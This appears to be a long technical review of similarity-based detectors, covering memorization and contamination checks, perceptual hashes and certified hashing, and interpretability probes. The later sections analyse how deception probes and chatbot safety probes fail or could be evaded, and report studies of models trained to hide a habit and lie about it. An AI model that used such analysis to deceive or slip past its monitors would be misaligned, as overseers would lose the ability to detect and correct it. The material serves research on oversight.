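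Nasr and colleagues generated 500 outputs from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-repeated training pictures, 175 million in all. A generator normally produces a different picture each time, so they suspected memorization when at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical. They compared pixels instead of embeddings. Whole pictures often seemed similar only because they shared a grey background, so they cut each picture into 16 tiles and measured the distance between two pictures by the pair of tiles that differed most. They found 94 outputs within a pixel distance of 0.15 from a training picture, and inspection by hand brought the total to 109.

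That is about one caption in 3,200, compared with one flagged output in 53 for Somepalli and colleagues. The difference is surprising because generators are more likely to memorize pictures that appear many times in the training data, but much of it probably comes from how each study defined a match. SSCD can flag a picture for a copied sofa or background, whereas Nasr and colleagues required nearly the whole picture to match. The 1.88% may also include false matches. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), which tested 100,000 prompts from real users, found that some high SSCD scores came only from simple textures.

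The rate of copying also depends on the model. Google's Imagen reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most-repeated training pictures in a similar test.

Pixel distance has its own problem with plain pictures. When Nasr and colleagues tested small generators trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, nearly all the closest matches were blue skies and green landscapes. They corrected for this by comparing each distance with the distances to other training pictures:

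adjusted distance = distance to the nearest picture / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest)

Suppose a generated blue sky is about 0.06 from each of its 50 nearest training pictures. Its adjusted distance is 2. A real copy might be 0.07 from its original but 0.2 on average from its 50 nearest pictures, which gives an adjusted distance of 0.7. The adjustment correctly ranks the copy as the closer match. With this method, the researchers found 1,280 copied pictures, about 2.5% of the collection. But when Kriplani, Pham and colleagues repeated the test with 5,000 outputs in *SolidMark* (2025), most of the strongest matches were still blurry pictures in nearly one colour, not copies.

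### Testing the measures themselves

Partial copies are the best-documented cause of missed matches. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, describes "template" copies, in which a generator reproduces most of a training picture but varies part of it. These copies still appeared in newer systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. *Finding DoRI* (2025), which uses an SSCD threshold of 0.7, reports that template copies get lower scores even though their composition matches the original. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that earlier researchers used the same threshold to separate template copies from exact ones. A check that requires a score of 0.7 therefore misses every copy those researchers labelled a template.

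Somepalli and colleagues explain why comparing one embedding per picture must miss some copying. If an output contains a car from one picture and a tree from another, it cannot lie very close to both originals unless the originals lie fairly close to each other. For unrelated pictures whose embeddings are at right angles, an output equally similar to k of them can have a cosine similarity of at most 1/√k to each. This limit is 0.71 for two sources and 0.45 for five, so a collage of five such pictures would match none of them at a threshold of 0.5.

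Comparing pictures patch by patch can help detect partial copies. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) tested this on pairs in which one picture contained 100%, 50%, 25% or none of the other. The patch-by-patch score averaged 0.97, 0.51, 0.27 and 0.02, close to the true shares, while SSCD's scores for the partial copies varied more widely. The test probably favoured the patch-by-patch score, because the partial copies were made by swapping patches.

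SSCD's results also often differ from people's judgments of which pictures are too similar. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi et al., 2025) tested SSCD on 4,000 pairs of pictures that people had rated from 0 to 5, counting ratings of 4 or more as infringing copies. At the threshold with the best F1 score, SSCD classified only 43.65% of the pairs correctly. Labeling every pair a non-copy would have been correct for about 73%. The published scores imply that SSCD caught roughly five in six of the copies, but only about 30% of the pairs it flagged were copies. A detector trained on 36,000 pairs from the same collection reached 79.90% accuracy, but only 61.67% on pictures of cartoon characters, where guessing would give 50%. However, the ratings measure resemblance, and two pictures can look very similar without one being a copy.

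Pictures made from a common template can cause false matches even at strict thresholds. *MONET* (2026) used SSCD to remove duplicates from a dataset and shows examples of these false matches that scored above 0.9.

Kriplani and colleagues tried to measure memorization without judging similarity. They gave each training picture a grey border of random brightness, trained a generator on the results, and then had it add the border to a training picture. Nothing in the picture indicates the right brightness, so a model can reproduce it consistently only by memorizing it. Some methods for reducing memorization had lowered SSCD scores by 4% to 16% in an earlier study, but they changed the number of correct borders by less than 7%, sometimes increasing it.

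This suggests that a model's similarity score can fall without the model remembering less, but the evidence is weak. At the strictest tolerance, the reported changes were at most three borders out of about 55. If the researchers tested each of their 5,000 pictures once and spread the brightness values evenly, guessing alone would have got about 50 right. The signal was clearer for repeated pictures. Among those that appeared five times, the model recalled at least one border for 36%, compared with about 5% expected from guessing.

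### Recovering the true rate from the flagged rate

Suppose that a generator produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are copies. The check catches 80% of the copies (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other outputs:

correct flags = 50 × 0.80 = 40

false flags = 9,950 × 0.005 ≈ 50

The check flags about 90 outputs, and only 40 of them are copies. The flagged rate is 0.9%, nearly twice the true rate of 0.5%, even though it misses a fifth of the copies.

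The flagged rate is the sum of the correct and false flags, divided by the number of outputs. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-match rate) / (recall − false-match rate)

In the example, this is (0.9% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%), or about 0.5%. The estimate depends heavily on the false-match rate. At a rate of 0.3%, the same 90 flags would give an estimate of about 75 copies, and at 0.9% the estimate would be zero. A developer who tested the check on 1,000 known non-copies would expect three false flags at 0.3%, five at 0.5% and nine at 0.9%, and counts that small vary too much by chance to tell the rates apart reliably. The test also has to use the full training set, because false matches increase with the size of the set.

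Inspecting all the flagged outputs by hand removes this problem. Dividing the 40 confirmed copies by the recall of 0.8 gives a corrected total of 50. But the recall has to apply to the kinds of copy the model makes. A figure measured on resized photographs would be too high for template copies, so the corrected total would be too low.

Somepalli and colleagues argue that their results underestimate copying, because they searched only a small part of the training data and their detectors would have missed some copies. That is plausible, but false matches inflate the figure, and without measured error rates nobody can calculate the true rate from the reported 1.88%.

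Some studies report the 95th percentile of SSCD similarity instead of counting the outputs flagged as copies. Among 10,000 outputs, that is roughly the 500th-highest score. If only 50 outputs are copies, that score probably belongs to an output that isn't a copy, and removing every copy would barely change it. Kriplani and colleagues recommend counting outputs above several thresholds. *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the average, the 95th percentile and the share above 0.5, so a single unsuitable measure is less likely to mislead readers.

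### Near-copies in text

For text, the simplest check looks for exact matches between a model's output and its training data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a filter that blocked every exact match, but the model still produced training text in slightly altered form. Small changes to the prompt were enough to cause this, and sometimes the original prompt was too. Like MD5, an exact filter misses copies that have been slightly altered.

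*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore also counts a passage as extracted when the output is within a set distance of the original.

A tester who already has the suspected text does not need embeddings or a search. They can give the model the start of a passage and calculate how likely it is to continue with the author's exact words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so for a continuation of 50 tokens the calculation is:

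P(exact continuation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will reproduce a whole 50-token passage about 61% of the time. At 80% per token, the chance falls to about one in 70,000.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 14 models had memorized from 200 books. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could directly read the probabilities they assigned to text. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the first few words were enough to extract nearly the whole book almost word for word.

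An embedding collision cannot affect this kind of test. But the test can only find copying from books that someone thought to try, and it would miss a close paraphrase.

### Rephrased test questions

Paraphrases matter most when a developer checks for contamination, meaning test questions in the training data. Developers often look for long runs of words that appear in both, but rewording a question can break up those runs. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on widely used tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Word matching can also raise false alarms, for instance when two different questions have the same answer options.

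Embeddings can find reworded questions, but high similarity does not prove that two questions are the same. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined 128,408 pairs of training items and test questions. True duplicates became more common as similarity rose, but they were rare and hard to find. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) instead searches for runs of words, allowing some substitutions, insertions and deletions. Hand checks of 36 cases that only this search flagged found both real contamination and false positives.

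The right threshold also depends on the subject. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) says that security texts tend to look alike because they share so many technical terms. This resembles accidental collisions between portraits. The cybersecurity model's developers raised their similarity threshold to 0.8 and had a language model review some of the matches, but they warn that the results still depend on such settings.

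### Who might want the check to fail?

| Source of the error | How it could happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The copy is partial, the picture is plain, or unrelated texts share many terms | Strong, from the tests of images and text |
| A user extracting protected text | The model returns a slightly altered copy | Ippolito and colleagues demonstrated this against an exact-match filter |
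| A developer who wants a low count | The developer chooses a strict definition of a copy, a small sample or a favourable summary | Choices vary widely, but these studies do not show anyone choosing one to mislead |
| Someone who alters outputs before the check | Small pixel changes alter the embedding | Shown in laboratory tests |
| Training that rewards passing | The model learns to make copies that the check does not recognise | Indirect only |

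Choices made in good faith can greatly change the result of a memorization check. SSCD thresholds for copying range from 0.5 to 0.85 in these studies. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) used the highest, which may be reasonable because real pictures of embryos look much alike. The researchers checked 50 random outputs for each setting and saw no sign of memorization, but a sample that small is compatible with a true copying rate of up to about 6%.

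Deliberate changes to the outputs can defeat SSCD here, as they can in provenance lookup. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, measured how often SSCD scored a pair of copies higher than a pair of different pictures. This fell from 98.6% of the time to 5.7% after an attacker with white-box access changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, so the ranking was almost completely reversed. To defeat a memorization check this way, though, someone would have to alter the pictures between the generator and the check.

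*CopyJudge* provides the closest evidence on what happens when a system is rewarded for passing a memorization check. Liu and colleagues built a judge from several AI models that debate how similar two pictures are. They then had a language model rewrite prompts until the judge's score fell below a threshold. The average score, measured by the same judge, fell from 0.869 to 0.468. A second method used an automated search that received a higher reward for a lower score. Neither method retrained the image generator, and nothing indicates that it learned to hide copies. But a lower score could mean less copying or copies that the judge no longer recognises, and the judge's score does not distinguish between the two.

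Research on reducing memorization has a milder version of this problem. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) treats a lower SSCD score as better, and *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses SSCD to label outputs as memorized. A new detector tested against those labels can look accurate while missing the same partial copies that SSCD misses. Human raters, or a measure not used to develop the method, could reveal those missed copies.

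## Do detectors of concepts inside a model share the weakness?

Concept detectors can also have collisions, because they reduce a long list of numbers to a few scores. They make many errors even when nobody is attacking them. It is less clear how easily an attacker could fool one. An attacker targeting a chatbot's detector usually writes text instead of adjusting pixels, can't see the activations, and still needs a useful answer from the model.

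### Three designs

The safety checker released with the image generator Stable Diffusion is the closest relative of a perceptual hash. *DiffGuard* (2024) describes how it works:

1. The checker computes the CLIP embedding of the finished picture.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between that embedding and 17 fixed vectors, each of which represents a sensitive concept.
3. It blacks out the picture if any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept.

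The developers published the 17 reference vectors without clearly identifying the concepts they represent. Researchers still use similar detectors. For example, *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) evaluates generated pictures with Q16, which also compares a CLIP embedding with stored vectors.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested the Stable Diffusion checker and seven other detectors on about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. The average F1 score was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures, but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Some detectors trained only on real pictures did worse on generated ones. The people who labelled the pictures agreed only moderately, so even an excellent detector would not have scored 1.

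A linear probe works on the activations of a model while it runs. It calculates a weighted sum and converts it to a probability:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, w₁ to w_d are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that training sets the weights and the constant to minimise errors on labelled examples.

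Suppose a layer has only four activations, the weights are (0.5, −1, 0.25, 2), and b is −1. The probe raises an alarm when the probability is above 50%, that is, when the score is above zero.

| Internal state | Calculation | Score | Probability | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 0.5, 4, 1) | 1 − 0.5 + 1 + 2 − 1 | 2.5 | 92% | Yes |
| B: (0, −1.5, 0, 1) | 0 + 1.5 + 0 + 2 − 1 | 2.5 | 92% | Yes |
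| C: (2, 0.5, 4, −0.5) | 1 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 − 1 | −0.5 | 38% | No |

States A and B have little in common but get the same score. State C differs from A in only one activation but falls on the other side of the plane.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, give its two steps:

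features = φ(W_enc × h + b_enc)

reconstructed activations = W_dec × features + b_dec

The function φ sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts the tables W_enc and W_dec so that the few remaining features can reconstruct the activations. Before φ is applied, each feature is a weighted sum, like a probe's score. Unlike with a probe, training finds the features without labels or a concept chosen in advance. People or language models then look at the texts that activate each feature and name it.

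The name given to a feature may describe it poorly. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features of CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings to human-labelled concepts, then tested the matches by changing particular attributes. Increasing the number of features sometimes made the matches worse.

### One direction out of 4,096

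A layer with 4,096 activations defines a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a linear probe's weights define one direction in it. Any internal state h splits into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it:

h = c × w + r, where w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆r₄₀₉₆ = 0

The score depends only on c, so the remainder r can vary in 4,095 independent directions without changing it. In the small example, A and B have the same c but different remainders.

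A random change to the activations therefore has little effect on the probe's score. On average, only 1/4,096 of the change's squared length lies along the probe's direction, so it typically shifts the activations in that direction by 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its size. A change of the same size aimed along that direction moves the score about 64 times as far. Random and deliberate pixel changes differed similarly in their effect on NeuralHash.

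Reading more layers does not remove the directions a probe ignores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that uses 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. It combines 188,416 numbers but still uses only one direction in that larger space. It needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

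The information a probe ignores is still in the model. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never produce the same final state, and they wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the states at one layer. So two prompts can get the same probe score even though their states in the model differ.

None of this proves that anyone can exploit a probe. A detector is supposed to ignore most of the activations. A probe for questions about explosives should give them a high score in English and in French, whether the writer is polite or rude. Giving two states the same score is an error only if one contains the concept and the other does not.

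An attacker also can't set the activations directly, but has to choose a prompt from which the model computes them. Infinitely many activation states share any given score, but there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, and some of those states may be far from any that a prompt produces. The attacker would need a prompt that puts the activations on the wrong side of the plane and still makes the model do what they want. Experiments are needed to determine whether such prompts exist and how hard they are to find.

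### What a deception probe measures

A probe can also fail because training picked the wrong direction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups of examples, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) stresses that this information may not be about the concept the probe is named after. In one of the paper's control tests, probes could detect whether a model had been instructed to lie even from responses that stated nothing true or false.

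In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the best-known deception probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in scenarios where a model deceived without such an instruction, for example about insider trading (design summarised in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, 2026). They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

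In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The probe still separated honest from deceptive responses well enough to be useful, but the headline figure had depended heavily on the threshold.

Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A high AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. The probe used one model's activations while that model replayed another model's actions, which may have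 made the task harder.

An average over two kinds of deception can mislead too. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall scores of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two language models. When the researchers separated the test responses by kind, the detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on lies that an instruction had prompted, but 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous lies. Oversight is mostly concerned with spontaneous lies, since people already know when they have told a model to lie.

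von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the reason. They had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. At first, the true answers followed an ordinary assistant's instructions and the false ones followed a character's, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instructions. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the same character's instructions.

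In a third test, the correct answer always broke a formatting rule. A model asked to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets might answer "(13)", which is correct but uses the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which follows the rule but is incorrect. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. A figure below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Probe's training examples | Different instructions | Same instructions | Correct answer breaks a rule |
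|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired honest and dishonest replies (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including correct answers that break an instruction (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

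The last column strongly suggests that the first four probes partly measured obedience. True answers in their training examples usually complied with what the model was supposed to do, so the two properties pointed in similar directions. The researchers' own probe did better because they had trained it on cases where truth and obedience conflict, which also makes its perfect score in the last column unsurprising. They had not trained it on the 15 characters, so those results are better evidence.

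One objection is that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying in the usual sense. The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe meant to detect an intention to deceive might reasonably not flag such role-play, but it should not score the false answers as more honest than the true ones.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on flattering lies and in cases where the user expected a false answer. These errors are accidental false matches and missed matches. They are more like CLIP confusing pictures that share a subject than like a forged NeuralHash, because the detector measures something related to the intended property.

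### Probes that guard chatbots

Companies use probes mainly to detect dangerous requests, a simpler task than judging a model's honesty. Two reports from January 2026 describe systems built for real users.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. In the study, they trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of harmless code.

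| Test | Plain linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that became harmful over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

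The plain probe failed on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, and harmless tokens score −1 each. The request alone averages 4. When 900,000 harmless tokens surround it, the average falls to about −1, so the probe misses the request even if nobody has disguised it.

Using the highest score instead of the average creates the opposite problem, because a long prompt contains many harmless tokens that could score highly by accident. The same effect occurs when a reference set grows. One probe that used the maximum of a moving average missed only 1.7% of the harmful requests in long prompts, but wrongly flagged 13.6% of the long harmless ones. The improved probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

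Changing how the probe combined its scores fixed most of the failure without any long prompts in training, so the activations already contained the necessary information. Conversations that gradually became harmful remained difficult, and Kramár and colleagues write that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues built a system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe monitors every conversation. When its score is high enough, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

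The two detectors made fairly independent errors. Their scores on attempted attacks agreed less than those of two separate language models, although all of them had learned from similar data. Combining the two detectors worked better than using either alone. A second fingerprint built on the same encoder lacks this kind of independence from the first. However, the probe wrongly flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate models did.

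In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the complete system. No single approach got answers to all eight target questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to beat, but weaker evidence that it improves on the earlier two-stage version, which had no probe. Testers found five serious weaknesses in that version in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000, so finding only one could easily be luck. Because the testers attacked the whole system, the result also doesn't show how hard the probe is to beat by itself.

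### Concept explanations and sparse features

Some tools use a concept's direction to explain a model's decision rather than to raise an alarm. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, starts with pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and random pictures that don't. A linear classifier separates their activations, and the direction perpendicular to its dividing plane becomes the concept vector. TCAV then measures whether moving a zebra picture's activations along this vector would make the model more confident that the picture shows a zebra. If so, TCAV counts stripes as important to the decision.

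In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) slightly altered the example pictures given to TCAV, without changing the model. TCAV then rated scales as less important for recognising snakes than before. In another test, it rated corgis as important for recognising honeycombs. The size of the effect varied with the concept, the class and the layer. Pictures altered using one network also changed the explanations for two networks of different designs.

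A concept vector may depend on a few dozen example pictures (Brown and Kvinge used 40), so anyone who supplies them can affect every later explanation. Doing so amounts to tampering with the reference set, which Apple tried to prevent by accepting only codes that two organisations had submitted. An auditor who takes examples from the web is more exposed to such tampering than one who takes their own photographs.

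The vectors also vary without an attacker. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that choosing different random comparison pictures produces different vectors and different TCAV scores for the same model and concept. Using more pictures makes the vector more stable but doesn't always stabilize the TCAV score.

Li and colleagues changed or added one token at a time in short texts and compared which sparse autoencoder features were most active before and after. In their main test, on the language model Gemma 2 9B, a deliberately chosen token left only about 20% to 30% of the original features among the most active. When they aimed for the features of an unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text's features. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual features they selected.

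The changes barely affected linear probes that Li and colleagues trained on the same model's activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a text was harmful or had a positive tone. The share of cases the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points across three models and four collections of text. The activations still contained the broad concept, even though the list of active features looked very different.

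The researchers chose the tokens to disturb the autoencoder, so this comparison does not show how a probe would cope with tokens chosen to disturb the probe. The comparison is also a little unfair to the autoencoders, because many of the texts had only 10 to 20 tokens. Replacing one token in such a short text can change its meaning, and some of the features should then change too.

A test with synonyms avoids most of that problem. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, about 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, depending on the model and autoencoder. None of the individual features the researchers tracked switched on or off. Ordinary rewording may therefore pose little risk to an overseer who relies on one well-chosen feature, but an overseer who compares whole lists of features would see meaningless changes.

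### Controlling the input

The conditions that made NeuralHash's weakness exploitable apply differently to each design. Someone uploading a photograph can change every pixel slightly, but a chatbot user, who controls the whole prompt, has to choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary and can't make such tiny changes. Gradients are therefore a rougher guide to which tokens to choose, though Li and colleagues' results show they can still help.

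The Stable Diffusion checker falls between these cases. Salman and colleagues showed that CLIP is easy to fool with altered pixels, but in normal use the generator passes its picture straight to the checker, and the user controls only the prompt. If a website used the same checker on uploaded pictures, the uploader would control the pixels, and the published attacks on CLIP would apply much more directly.

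### Seeing the model's internals

Apple had to put NeuralHash on its customers' devices. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep the model, the activations and the probe secret, so the user sees only an answer or a refusal. An attacker learns less from that than from a black-box hash that returns a full code. The company can also watch for suspicious runs of attempts.

These advantages disappear when a developer lets anyone download the model. Outsiders can then compute its activations and train their own probes, which may resemble the developer's if the training examples are similar. The Stable Diffusion checker has no secrecy, because its encoder, concept vectors and thresholds are public.

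### Keeping the model useful

Someone who wants forbidden help from a chatbot needs the model to interpret the request correctly and answer it well. The probe uses the same activations as the rest of the model, so a prompt that keeps the probe from detecting the dangerous subject may also keep the model from interpreting the request correctly. Perceptual hashes lack this protection, because a photograph altered to evade a hash only needs to look right to a person, and the hash network's embedding plays no part in how the picture looks.

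Cunningham and colleagues measured how two ways of disguising requests affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This difference suggests that another disguise might reduce accuracy less. The protection that this loss of accuracy provides also depends on what the probe measures. Hiding the concept should make the answer worse if the model needs the probe's direction for the task. But if the direction only tends to accompany the concept, as obedience accompanies truth, it could change without much effect on the answer.

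An attacker who wants false alarms only has to raise the probe's score and doesn't need a useful answer from the model. Flooding the second stage or its human reviewers may therefore be easier than evading the probe, whereas evasion is the easier attack on perceptual hashes. The studies above measured how often probes flag harmless requests by accident, but none of them tested this kind of attack.

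### Training can move the target

NeuralHash's network stays fixed while people alter pictures to fool it, but a language model's activations change whenever its developer trains it further. A probe fitted to the old activations may no longer fit the new ones. This could be just a side effect of the training, but if the training happened to reward responses that a detector did not flag, the change could also help the model conceal something.

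Cooney and colleagues provide the best evidence on how training affects detection. They trained 13 models to have a hidden habit and deny it. One believed that its user was female and chose feminine word forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The models' written reasoning showed that they held the beliefs they denied, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the denials were lies.

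They compared detectors on the original models, instructed to lie, and on these models. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly cleared. The Goldowsky-Dill type of probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The researchers had trained new probes for each model, so outdated probe weights don't explain the drops.

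Reshaped activations may not explain the first probe's failure either. It did almost as badly when the researchers gave an untrained model the same gender secret through instructions, so it apparently could not reliably detect that kind of lie. The second probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which makes training a more likely cause of its decline. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so some of the signal survived, but the thresholds set on ordinary conversations were in the wrong place to pick it up.

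Nobody trained these models to evade the probes, so the results can't show how far such training would shift a model's activations. Cooney and colleagues call training models this way an important next step.

One way to keep a probe's target fixed during training is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* did this while training models with a lie detector. The original model processed the new model's responses, and the detector used the original's activations. The conclusions held when the researchers repeated the measurement with detectors trained on the new models' activations. Training can still change the text that the frozen copy receives. The copy also cannot access anything that the new model represents internally but leaves out of its response.

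## Which defences work, and what do they guarantee?

Most defences have only withstood the attacks that researchers tried. A few come with a proof that no change within a certified radius can alter a picture's match decision, even one made by an attack nobody has invented yet. The proofs for fingerprints cover only small changes to pixel values, however, so an attacker can still make a larger change or a different kind, such as a crop.

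### Training a hash with provable limits

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CERTPHASH*, trained neural networks to imitate existing hashes while resisting attack. The networks learned to reproduce the codes that PhotoDNA or PDQ gives to a large set of pictures. To make them robust, Yang and colleagues built the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, from three terms:

loss = evasion term + λ × collision term + μ × stability term

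The evasion term is an upper limit on how far a picture's code could be from the correct code after any change of a given size. The collision term adds a penalty when such changes could bring the codes of two different pictures within the match threshold. The stability term keeps the calculated limits from becoming too loose early in training, then fades out. The weights λ and μ set how much the collision and stability terms count.

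The first two terms can conflict, because resisting evasion requires codes that barely change when a picture is altered, while resisting collisions requires the codes of different pictures to stay far apart. A network that gave every picture the same code would be impossible to evade, but it would score badly on both terms because that code would be far from the correct one for most pictures and every pair of pictures would match.

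To calculate the limits, the software passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that multiplies its input by 2, 3 and 4 in turn, replacing negative results with zero.

| Step | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Input after any permitted change | −1 | 2 |
| Multiply by 2 | −2 | 4 |
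| Replace negative values with 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Multiply by 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Multiply by 4 | 0 | 48 |

The output stays between 0 and 48 for any change the attacker makes within the permitted limit. If every output between 0 and 48 would still match the stored code, the attacker cannot evade a match with changes within that limit.

The ranges can be much wider than necessary. For example, x − x is always 0, but software that treats the two copies of x separately would give a range of −3 to 3 for the input above. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that an attack exists. Certified training helps partly by producing networks whose ranges stay narrow. On photographs, it took about five times as long as ordinary training, but it doesn't slow down the finished hash.

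### What the 100% and 95% figures cover

CertPHash's main result is a certified non-evasion rate of 100% on 10,000 test photographs. This means that no attacker could stop any of these photographs from matching its own stored code by changing each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the software could prove this for only 0.01% of the photographs. The photographs were only 64 by 64 pixels, and the network was trained on PhotoDNA's codes.

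The certified non-collision rate of 95% comes from a smaller, four-layer network trained on handwritten digits and PDQ's codes, because the collision calculation was too demanding to run on the larger network. The calculation works backwards from each test digit's code to a range of images that could match it, then checks whether the ranges for different digits overlap.

This second guarantee covers only images within 96 steps of a digit in the test set. A targeted collision starts from a different picture, which may lie outside that range. When Yang and colleagues attacked the digit network directly, they still forced collisions in 21% of attempts, and the largest change to any pixel averaged about 13 steps. On photographs, larger changes produced collisions in 19% of attempts, only slightly better than the 22% for ordinary adversarial training. The evidence that CertPHash resists evasion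 is much stronger. In a similar attack with changes slightly beyond the certified size, 1% of attempts evaded CertPHash, compared with 69% for adversarial training.

Neither guarantee covers crops or rotations. These move the contents of a picture, so many pixels change by far more than 8 steps even though the picture looks much the same. Yang and colleagues tested such edits by experiment. CertPHash's AUROC for telling copies from different pictures averaged 0.98 over 16 kinds of alteration, compared with 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. This version of CertPHash was trained against changes of only 1 step, but in a separate test on explicit images, the 1-step and 8-step versions scored almost the same.

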